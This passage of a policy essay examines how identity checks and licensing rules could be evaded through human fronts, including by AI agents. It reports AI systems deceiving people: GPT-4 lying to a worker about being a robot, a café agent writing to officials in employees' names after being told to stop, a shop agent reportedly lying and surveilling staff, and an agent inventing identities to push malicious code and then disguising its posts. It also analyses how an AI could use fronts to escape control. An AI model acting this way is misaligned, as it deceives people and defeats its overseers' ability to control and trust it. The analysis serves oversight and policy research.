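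The researchers tested rules from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. The rules require countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. The researchers argue that in practice this depends on the agents, because few company registers collected the information. They counted an agent as compliant if it asked for properly certified proof of the customer's identity.

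The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. The researchers randomly assigned different versions to the agents. The basic version, used for comparison, carried no special sign of risk. Others suggested that the customer might be corrupt or linked to terrorism, mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in replies between versions probably resulted from the emails and not from differences between the agents.

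Of the agents' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including the 22% that asked for no identity documents at all. At most 52% therefore complied with the rules. One agent had told the researchers in an earlier approach that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

Agents paid little attention to risk. They were less likely to reply to a customer who claimed to work in government procurement in a very corrupt country, but those who did reply were less likely to ask for certified documents. They were more careful with customers who might be linked to terrorism and offered them fewer anonymous companies, but one agent offered such a customer anonymity for an extra $25. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even with a warning about penalties, but offering extra money sharply reduced requests for certified documents. Most of the agents who broke the rules therefore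 probably did not do so only out of ignorance.

These rates matter more than they might for a licensing authority, because someone who wants a company can keep emailing agents until a careless one replies, whereas an applicant for a banking licence usually has to satisfy one particular regulator. If 22% of replies ask for no documents and the replies are independent, a customer who hears from ten agents has about a 92% chance of finding at least one who asks for none.

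### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Agents in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Britain. Agents in poorer countries did at least as well as those in rich ones. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a smaller 2012 test in which a radio journalist set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize agent followed the identity rules, but the Delaware agent asked no questions.

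The most likely explanation is that many tax havens supervised their agents and many rich countries did not. The United States did not license formation agents when the researchers ran the experiment. Several countries that did regulate them had nearly perfect records, which suggests that this kind of identity check can work. This doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference, because the researchers could randomise the emails but not the countries' laws.

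Governments had also quickly written the international rules into law. In their later book of the same name, Findley and colleagues argue that this had not solved the problem, because compliance depends on what firms do. A survey of national laws would therefore have been a poor guide to which countries were easiest for a criminal to use. The ranking is now more than a decade old, and some countries may have changed places.

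### The same question for banks

Findley, Nielson and Sharman then tested banks, which face much closer supervision than most formation agents. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they formed a variety of shell companies and used them to request accounts by email from the world's internationally connected banks. Some companies looked likely to be involved in corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The rules require banks to examine risky customers more closely.

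The banks barely distinguished between the shell companies, if at all, when deciding whether to respond, offer an account or identify the owners. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the companies claimed annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. The amount made little difference, so the banks were not simply chasing profit either. They tended to accept or reject a customer outright rather than run a background check.

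The researchers suggest that banks follow set routines that hardly change with the customer. This is plausible, but a bank may also reject all unsolicited inquiries from small foreign companies and so have no need to rank them by risk. In the experiment, such a policy would look like carelessness even if it kept most criminals out.

Accounts of the experiment differ on how sensitive to risk the formation agents included for comparison were. ICIJ, an organisation of investigative journalists, reports that they were even less sensitive than the banks. Nielson (2021) writes that smaller and less regulated intermediaries seemed more sensitive. He is one of the researchers, so his account deserves more weight, but it would be unwise to conclude from such conflicting accounts that either business is better at spotting risky customers.

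### From an email to a company

An email reply is weak evidence that a criminal could have obtained the company or account. An agent that didn't mention identity documents might have asked for them before accepting payment or filing the papers. A bank that sounded welcoming might have refused after its compliance staff looked at the application. The experiments may therefore overstate how easy it is to obtain either.

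Other errors instead overstate how well agents check identity. The researchers counted an agent as compliant if it asked for the right documents, even though it might not have noticed a forgery. It would almost certainly have accepted a genuine passport from somebody acting for someone else. So a perfect score would show only that an agent tried to check identity, and the experiment couldn't measure whether any agent would have found a hidden controller.

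Missing replies are also hard to interpret. Some agents may have found the email suspicious, and others may never have seen it. The 48% applies only to replies, so if half of the emails had gone unanswered, 24% of all emails would have received a non-compliant reply. The share of all emails is a better estimate of one email's chance of success, but it matters less to a criminal who can send hundreds.

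A stronger experiment would recruit real people to act as fronts and, with the regulator's permission, have them form companies through a random sample of agents. This would cost far more per attempt, but neither GAO nor the political scientists have tested what happens when a real, suitable person applies on behalf of somebody else, the arrangement BCCI and the Oklahoma law firms relied on.

### Britain verifies its directors

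Britain has since added identity checks to its company register. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 requires directors and "people with significant control" (roughly, the beneficial owners) to verify their identity, either directly with the government or through an authorised formation agent, accountant or lawyer. New directors have had to do this since 18 November 2025, and existing directors had until November 2026.

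This should make it much harder to register an invented director, or to use a stranger's details as Arbismart's Lithuanian company apparently did. The option to verify through an agent is a possible weakness, because many agents in the shell company experiment, including those in rich countries, did not ask for proper identification. British agents must now be registered and supervised to do this work. That should help, since regulated agents did well in the experiment, but a dishonest director can still choose the least careful registered agent.

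The number of people who verified in the transition year is a poor measure of success because it shows how many directors complied but not how many false identities the check would catch. The number of directors who didn't verify is equally hard to interpret, since some may not exist and others may have forgotten or abandoned a company that never traded. Companies House could measure the detection rate by sending agents a few hundred applications in invented names and counting how many they approved.

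Verification reveals very little about who controls a company, because the register can verify only the names it receives. The plumber in the Estonian case and Windler, the Oklahoma paralegal, could both have passed verification. The law requires a company to name the people who control it from behind the scenes, but a company that wants to hide them can leave them out or name someone else.

One indirect benefit of giving each person a single verified identity is that Companies House can reliably count how many companies they direct, even if they spell their name differently each time. A similar count would have picked out the people who served most often as straw owners in Oklahoma.

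### Singapore tests the nominees

Singapore has tried to regulate the supply of nominees instead. Every company there needs at least one resident director, so foreign owners often pay a local to take the post, as they did in Estonia. Since June 2025, anyone in the business of serving as a nominee director must be appointed through a registered corporate service provider, which must first assess whether they are fit and proper. Companies must also tell the registrar which directors are nominees and whom they act for.

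The fit-and-proper assessment mainly checks character and competence. It could keep out a bankrupt or a convicted fraudster, and a strict provider might reject someone who couldn't explain a director's duties. However, it doesn't show who gives the nominee instructions.

The duty to disclose comes closer to identifying who is in control, because nominees must say whom they represent. An honest foreign owner can answer and carry on, and the authorities can then examine the arrangement, but a dishonest one can give the name of a second front. The nominee may not realise this, especially if all their instructions arrive by email. Like the dishonest owner, an AI would have to find another human to name, because it couldn't name itself as the person the nominee acts for.

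In Singapore, the companies that sell nominee directors also assess them, and a provider that rejects too many candidates will have fewer directors to offer its customers. When reporters questioned the Estonian agency that had supplied a weak candidate, it could say that the authorities had approved him. A Singapore provider can't use that excuse, but this will deter it from approving weak candidates only if the regulator regularly examines how it chose its nominees.

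The fit-and-proper rule also applies only to people who act as nominees as a business. It probably would not have covered the Estonian IT worker who joined a cryptocurrency firm's board as an unpaid favour. If the rule leads professional nominees to charge more or ask more questions, some hidden controllers will turn to friends, relatives and employees, whom no provider has to assess.

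## AI systems that face identity checks and hire people

Humans invented the applicants and wrote their letters in the undercover tests of licensing bodies and formation agents. Researchers have since put AI systems in a similar position, and one company has let them hire staff and apply for permits. Most of the checks these systems faced were much simpler than a banking regulator's.

### A simulated identity check

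Banks and payment companies must normally establish a new customer's identity, a process called a know-your-customer check. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, included a simple imitation of this check in a set of 20 evaluations. The set measured the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet and keep running without human help. One of those skills was getting money, which the AI would need to rent computers.

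The identity task in AISI's *RepliBench* required a model to produce a picture of an invented person's identity document and a matching selfie. All seven models AISI tested failed completely, often because their identity cards were far too simple. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers".

The same models did much better on tasks that didn't require a face check. They could use the websites of companies that rent out computing power, handle cryptocurrency payments, and, with some success, persuade simulated people to give them money. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model scored over 50% for succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would meet it. A licensing authority would probably be less lenient with an applicant that repeatedly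 submitted forgeries.

AISI expected results on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators came out after it had run the test. Scores on the wider set of evaluations were already rising. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 of them, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI gives no separate figure for the identity check and does not appear to have published one since. The 2025 failure may still be the latest public result, but it is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

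Even a model that passed every time would struggle to satisfy a licensing authority, because the simulated system examined only images, whereas a body such as HMRC also searches tax and credit records. Good forgeries might open an account at a payment company with lax checks, but an AI seeking a licence would do better to find a human who already had a passport and a tax and credit history.

### Hiring people online

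The best-known early case of an AI hiring a human comes from the GPT-4 safety tests that OpenAI published in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers set up the test and helped with the practical steps, so it was weak evidence that a model could find and manage workers alone. But it showed that a model could invent a plausible excuse when a human became suspicious.

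Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them in cryptocurrency through a marketplace called RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that nearly 600,000 people had registered for work. The number of registrations is weak evidence of how much work there was. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

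It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had arrived through channels meant for software and the rest through the ordinary website. A person can write a short program that posts tasks, so the 99 did not necessarily come from AI systems. Some do look automated, since one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, and another sent workers' answers straight to a computer program. The study would have missed any AI that operated a web browser, because it would have looked like a human visitor.

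Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog, says the story of bots hiring people was entirely untrue, and credits an investigation by Eva Wolfangel for the German newspaper Die Zeit. This second-hand account seems too sweeping given the timing of the posts. In its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman claims to have live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat. Most likely, software posted some of the tasks, while humans decided what most of the activity was for.

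Workers could not find out from the site. It labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had come through the software channels. Two researchers independently sorted the suspicious tasks into six categories:

| What the poster wanted | Tasks | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Online accounts opened, often in bulk | 8 | $13 |
| Somebody to stand in for another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
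| Places photographed or facts checked | 12 | $10 |
| Social media follows and comments | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups that earned the poster a referral reward | 5 | $4 |

The referral tasks are the most relevant to the check that the models failed in 2025. All five came through the software channels and offered workers $3 to $5 to register with a cryptocurrency exchange or similar platform and pass its identity check. Another task offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. So by early 2026 a program could advertise for a real person to pass an identity check for a few dollars, although the study doesn't establish that anybody completed these tasks.

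One of the stand-in tasks was closer to the work of a front. The poster wanted a native English speaker to appear as somebody else in job interviews and daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times", and offered $60 an hour for about 30 hours, or $1,800. A human may well have written the task. None of the six categories covers recruiting a company director or licence holder, which would be a much larger commitment. Helen Carrillo received $5,000 for each Oklahoma cannabis licence in her name, 200 times the median $25 that RentAHuman posters offered each worker.

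No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, and nobody wrote contract or labour law with AI employers in mind. A worker with a complaint would probably have to pursue the person or company running the agent, and might know only their display name. One of the study's authors applied for a small task, followed an Instagram page as the poster had asked and sent proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. The author lost very little, but someone owed $1,800 for a month of impersonation could face the same problem and would be in a worse position to go to court.

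*Know Your Agent*, a proposal in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), would require a firm to establish who operates an agent and which legal person is ultimately responsible for it before doing business with it. The firm would also check what the agent is authorised to do, and keep monitoring it because its software can change. These checks would help honest operators show who is answerable, but a dishonest operator could still name a front in its place.

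### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI systems behave in real businesses, has put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco boutique. The start-up's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. They then gave Luna its instructions and could simply observe.

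Luna had a company credit card, a telephone, email and access to the security cameras. AI Directory reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and found contractors to paint the shop. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time workers. The staff do what Luna physically can't. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves.

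Andon Labs said that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI. In an AISI survey, 90% of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI described this happening in commercial settings such as customer service. Luna's recruits still have their legal rights because their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports. They would have been much worse off if Luna had hired them for a company with an invented owner.

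The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. This is weak evidence, although Luna's reported access to security cameras makes the surveillance plausible.

Andon Market's home page describes the shop as "AI-owned" and is signed "Luna, Owner". This can't be true in law, but the humans who answer for the shop are easy to find, so it is not a straw man arrangement.

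A company could hide an AI's role with much the same paperwork. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anybody noticing, because its products and documents would look exactly the same. An inspector who visited Andon Market would find a lease with two human signatures, ordinary employment contracts and a person behind the counter. To find out who set the prices, the inspector would have to ask the staff where their instructions came from, as agents did on the Oklahoma farms.

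### A café's permits in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona oversees almost everything else, including hiring, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that Mona filed the paperwork for food licensing and tax registration, and that it runs roughly every half hour to deal with messages and decisions, then stops. Mona would therefore usually be inactive when an official dropped in.

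Mona could apply to the police for outdoor seating because their online service did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to prove who they are. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona applied successfully. Mona had never seen the street but submitted a sketch of it, and the police sent the application back for revision. Their request for evidence about the pavement had exposed a weakness unrelated to the applicant's identity.

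An alcohol licence is much harder to get. According to verksamt.se, the Swedish government's website for businesses, applicants must have managed their finances responsibly, have no recent criminal convictions and pass a test on the Alcohol Act. The local authority runs the test and examines the application, and nobody can transfer the licence without applying to the authority. These requirements are a small fit-and-proper test, which Mona could not have taken.

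Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again in another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

The names belonged to real people who worked for the business, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the emails. An official could have telephoned the employee and asked about the last message. This control check would have taken little effort, but officials had no obvious reason to make it, because a company's staff often write to licensing departments on its behalf.

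None of this is a documented case of an AI obtaining a regulated licence through a human proxy. Mona apparently acted to get a quicker reply, and Andon Labs, the human principal, employed the staff and could have shut the system down. But the company's control was weaker than it looked, because Mona did not always follow new instructions. To be sure of control, a manager has to remove the system's access to email, or at least read what it sends to officials.

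Andon Labs says it set up the café to find failures like this before AI agents operate without oversight. That purpose is reasonable, but the licensing officials did not work for Andon Labs and had not agreed to take part.

### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI that needed a front would have to persuade somebody to take the post. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, tested persuasion in 18,978 online conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most were about politics, and in those AI systems changed people's views more than ordinary participants, champion debaters and professional fundraisers did.

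In the last experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a company that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour for taking part and could win prizes of up to £1,000, so a lack of incentive probably doesn't explain the gap.

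Speed and volume seem to account for much of the AI's advantage. In the political conversations, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human. An AI passing as a person might therefore have to give up much of its advantage over the best humans. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and more persuasive than most recruiters.

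Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This matters for recruiting fronts because a false reassurance can do a lot to persuade someone to become a front. Kathleen Windler, the Oklahoma paralegal, said her employers had given her a false reassurance.

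Still, giving away part of a bonus just received is very different from signing a licence application. The participants had volunteered for online surveys and risked nothing. The effect also wore off, and when the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect any influence from either the AI or the fundraisers. A front has to keep cooperating for as long as the licence lasts, and may have to lie to an official. An AI could keep talking to its recruit throughout, but the experiment didn't test that.

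Many of the fronts in Oklahoma lent their names for a fee. Being able to pay may therefore matter more than being persuasive, and an AI with money might need to be only moderately convincing.

### False identities and a suspicious maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent invented people and used them to put pressure on a real person. AISI was testing seven models on computer security challenges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

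In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A maintainer, who looks after the project's code, must approve any changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to urge one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

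Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its task. Some faulty instructions led it to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real, and it warns against using one small set of events under unusual conditions to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI planned to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review the incident independently.

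Earlier models had failed to forge an identity when AISI set them that task, but the model in this incident created false people without being asked, because they were useful. The incident is therefore better evidence about motive than about ability. A GitHub account is far easier to get than a post at a bank, so the incident doesn't show that an AI could get false people past a regulator.

The maintainer only had to look at the code and judge it unsafe, without proving that the agent's supporters were invented. Similarly, licensing officials who visit a site can see that an office is empty, however many references the applicant supplies. But the maintainer's refusal depended on one person paying attention, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of these cases.

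The accounts also outlasted the runs that created them. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. An investigator could therefore have traced an account to the agent that opened it and still been wrong about which agent was using it.

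## Would the rules force an AI to recruit or deceive people?

There is no public case of an AI obtaining a regulated licence through a human front. The reason to expect one is an argument with three premises:

1. The AI is trying to run a business that needs a licence.
2. The authority grants the licence only if named humans fill certain posts.
3. No human who understands the arrangement is willing to direct the AI and answer for it.

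If all three premises are true, the AI must either recruit people to fill the posts or deceive people into filling them. The conclusion follows, but each premise has exceptions, and most of them give an AI an easier option than using a human front.

### Doing without a licence

An AI that only wants to earn money has little reason to choose a licensed trade. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists businesses that commentators think software could run, including data storage, bike rental, vending machines and online gambling. Of these, governments commonly vet the owners only of gambling businesses. The first premise therefore applies mainly to an AI that needs to do something only a licensed business may do, such as take deposits.

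Even then, the AI may be able to buy the service. An AI that wants to send money abroad can be a customer of a licensed money-transfer firm, whose managers have passed the test and really run the firm. The AI gives up control, since the firm can refuse a payment or freeze the account. Desai (2026) argues that software engineering already restrains AI agents in this way, perhaps better than the law restrains human agents. His main example is client-server design, in which one program sends a request that a program on somebody else's computer can carry out or refuse. An AI can't use persuasion to get past a fixed limit on a payment server, but the server enforces only the limits that somebody thought to build in.

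The licensed firm will still want to know who its customer is. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose identifiers that tie each AI agent to a responsible legal person, with further questions before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials. An AI with no such person behind it would then need a human front just to be a customer. Acting as that front is a much smaller favour than serving as a director, and posters on RentAHuman were already offering a few dollars for a completed identity check. Under the detailed version of the proposal, a business could also choose not to check an agent's identity, which is how GAO's investigators obtained radioactive material.

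Strict customer checks might shut an AI out of ordinary finance. Hadfield and colleagues warn that it could then turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment.

Finally, the AI could break the law and operate without a licence, as Zhu's companies did in Reedley. LoPucki expects companies run by software to have their greatest advantage in crime, because they have no body to arrest and are impossible to punish. The second reason is overstated, since a court can seize an AI's money and an investigator can switch off its servers. But an AI that operates without a licence or a front does avoid the risks that it might lose the licence or that a named officer might confess.

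### Can a company have no humans?

The second premise seems sound because licensing rules explicitly require humans, although some legal scholars think American company law already lets software run a company with no people in it.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) bases his case on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of company whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how an LLC makes decisions. In Bayern's scheme, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then transfers the software to the company and resigns. The company has no members left, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the software decides when it does so.

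Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, disputes the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a literal reading of the statutes might allow a company without members but would defeat their purpose, so the courts would not let the company continue after the founder left.

Bayern replies that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Alternatively, the operating agreement could make changes so difficult that the human members could never in practice remove the software. He points out that single-owner companies are now common, though lawyers once thought they were a dubious loophole. He also thinks one permissive state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed.

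Scherer's objection is strongest against the company with no members. It is weaker against Bayern's two alternatives because those companies have members, so a judge would need a different reason to close them.

LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. He argues that governments, particularly in the United States, can't determine who controls the companies they create, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. He also argues that one government couldn't easily ban such companies, because states compete for incorporation fees and a company can move. The formation agents' lax replies in the shell company experiment support his claim about detection. Laws on beneficial ownership have become stricter since he wrote, especially in the EU, but they still depend heavily on what the company declares.

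Even if Bayern is right about company law, his company could still fail to get a licence. He accepts that it would remain subject to outside regulation, which may prohibit its planned activities. A state that respects another state's rules on internal governance can still set its own conditions for a licence. For example, a company with no members would have nobody to name on HMRC's form for a money service business, and two companies that owned each other could only name each other. An official who asked for the humans behind them would find none and refuse the application.

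Telling the truth about such a company would therefore not help an AI get a licence. The AI would have to name people for the jobs, and those people would have to do the work or pretend to.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

A government could also change the second premise by letting companies without human managers into licensed trades. The Delaware bill would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and is waiting for the state legislature to return in January 2027. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for it in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Nay founded Norm Ai, which builds legal rules into AI systems, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that autonomous businesses are coming anyway and will go offshore, beyond the reach of the courts, if no American state gives them a lawful form.

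An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily affairs. A single member would supply its capital and would not normally have to pay its debts unless the member left it short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. For the first 30 months, AICs could operate only in a supervised trial.

Applications under the trial would still involve humans. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires the applicant to be an existing Delaware company or similar body, which then becomes the AIC's only member. The applicant must name an individual as its contact, disclose the convictions, investigations and sanctions of its key personnel, and swear that it can switch the AI off.

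The applicant may ask for exemptions from licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. The bill covers only Delaware agencies, so the committee in charge of the trial could not exempt an AIC from a federal licence or another state's. The bill also bars AICs from banking. An AIC in any other licensed trade would still need the usual named people unless the licensing agency agreed to waive that requirement.

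The bill also repeats a weakness of the British company register. The application form need not ask who the applicant's beneficial owners are, although the committee may. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, or 60 with an extension. A human front with a clean record could pass such a check.

James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, told Delaware's governor that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless behaviour, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the law professor Christopher Bruner complains that the state has no overall plan to deal with harm such companies might do. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a conflict of interest because the official who would run the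 trial wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it.

The most important criticism for licensing, reported by Fasken, is that an AIC's capital is a poor substitute for the fear of losing a job, a reputation or sometimes liberty, which the people who run an ordinary company feel. Capital is a poor substitute because the member can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. Fasken also mentions doubts about the activity logs that AICs would have to keep, since AI agents have altered records in recent incidents.

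### Human owners and AI managers

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. Its official acts would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate unique to it. Anyone harmed by an act could then trace it through the corporation to its owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The article calls this link from an AI's action to a human "thin" identity.

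The article's other aim, "thick" identity, is to sort AIs into stable actors with consistent goals, so that the law can deter them directly. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so an AI manager would be careful about which other AIs it trusted with the certificate. A court could deter the whole group by threatening to take the A-corp's resources, even if none of the AIs cared about the law.

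The certificate would help investigators, but it identifies the corporation, not the person who controls it. The law would require identifiable human owners, but Oklahoma's law did too, and Windler satisfied it on paper 300 times. Threatening to take a corporation's resources also works only if it has assets it can't move first. The Sumco companies ignored a fine of nearly $300 million.

Arbel and colleagues also respond to the objection that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop, which researchers call a treacherous turn. This is a serious problem for any system of deterrence, because penalties restrain an AI only while it expects to lose more than it gains by misbehaving. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that AIs need legal personhood, since existing liability and company law can hold somebody accountable for them.

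Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a two-company structure he calls a "proxy agency". An AI runs the operating company from day to day. A human controls the holding company, which owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing wants to set this up in Cyprus or Malta, where one company can be the director of another, and is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

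He discusses the objections that the structure would shield people from liability and that it only moves responsibility to a different company. He answers that the holding company remains liable, and that courts can look past a company to the people behind it when they have used it to avoid their obligations. But the holding company presumably has limited liability too, so an injured customer might have to prove such abuse before reaching anyone's personal assets. That is slow, and harder than suing a director who has agreed to answer for the business.

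A licensing authority would care more about the human at the top. If she understands the business and uses her veto when she should, she is a human principal and might pass a fit-and-proper test. But Brensing wants arbitrary interventions and unexplained shutdowns to have reputational and legal consequences, because he sees the arrangement as cooperation between humans and AI. Those consequences could make her hesitate when a regulator would want her to act at once.

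*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified legal persons, without making the systems themselves legal persons. It argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The register would help identify who is responsible when operators are honest, but a dishonest operator could still name a front, as with the Know Your Agent proposal.

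### People who would help knowingly

The third premise is the weakest, because plenty of people would willingly put their names to a business that an AI runs. Andon Labs already does this with a shop and a café. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes another open arrangement, in which a laboratory that wanted to promise an AI compensation for safe and useful work would sign contracts with several named people, because the AI can't be a party to a contract. Those people would knowingly act for the AI.

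A willing human removes the need for a front only if she is a real principal. If she can't overrule the AI, or never tries to, she would mislead the regulator by claiming to be in charge.

The premise best fits an AI that has escaped from its operators, or one whose operators have refused to let it start the business. Such an AI would struggle to recruit a principal honestly, because anyone who learned the truth might report it.

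An AI might do better with a manager the regulator has already approved. If it advises a bank's chief risk officer, it doesn't need to recruit her, submit an application or invent a CV. She told the truth when she said she would run the department, but she may slowly come to accept whatever the system recommends. She might not notice if it slanted its advice, since participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at detecting false claims.

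An AI in this position has less freedom than one with its own front. It can influence only the decisions the manager asks it about, and an auditor or a rival system may contradict it. She can also stop using it. But licensing authorities should probably worry about this more than about recruited fronts, because the manager has honestly passed every check and nothing in her application would look wrong.

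### Who gets deceived

The original argument treats recruitment and deception as alternatives, but an AI that recruits a front openly still has to deceive the regulator. The false claim differs from one arrangement to another:

| Arrangement | Does the named person know an AI is in charge? | False claim to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Principal who can overrule the AI and does so when needed | The AI is not in charge | None |
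| Paid front who knows the truth | Yes | The front controls the business |
| Front who takes emailed orders from a supposed human owner | No | The front controls the business, or the supposed owner does |
| Invented director | There is no such person | The director exists, is suitable and is in control |
| Approved manager who has come to sign whatever the AI advises | Perhaps not | None at first; later, that the manager oversees the decisions |

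Every false claim in the table concerns control, and only the invented director also has to get past an identity check.

A front who believes that she works for a reclusive foreign investor would sincerely tell the regulator so, just as Clifford may have believed the assurances he gave. The AI would then deceive both her and the regulator with the same story.

An AI could avoid all deception by disclosing the arrangement, but under current rules the authority would almost certainly refuse the licence. The rules therefore give an AI an incentive to deceive if it insists on controlling a licensed business and has no suitable principal. An AI that would accept less than control has several alternatives to deception.

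### The chance that five fronts last three years

As a simple model of the risk in using fronts, suppose a licence needs five named people for three years, and each has the same yearly chance *q* of exposing the arrangement, for instance by confessing or failing an interview. If these risks are independent, the probability that nobody exposes it is (1 − *q*)^15, because five people for three years make 15 person-years.

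If each front has a 10% risk of being exposed each year, the arrangement survives with probability 0.9^15, or about 21%. At 2%, the probability is 0.98^15, or about 74%. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often fronts give themselves away.

It depends just as much on independence. Suppose all five take orders through the same email account, and the only danger is that somebody discovers the account. They are then exposed together or not at all, so there are three yearly risks instead of 15:

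| Yearly risk per person | Survival if the risks are independent | Survival if all five share one risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 73% |
| 2% | 74% | 94% |

BCCI shows how much this can matter. The Federal Reserve later named seven of the shareholders as nominees, but it didn't see good evidence against them until more than nine years after the approval. If each nominee had an independent 10% risk of exposure each year, the chance of all seven lasting that long would have been about one in a thousand. With a single shared risk of 10% a year, it would have been about 38%. The shared risk is more realistic, because the side agreements for all seven were in BCCI's own offices. However, one case can't establish the true rate, and a much lower independent risk would also explain the delay.

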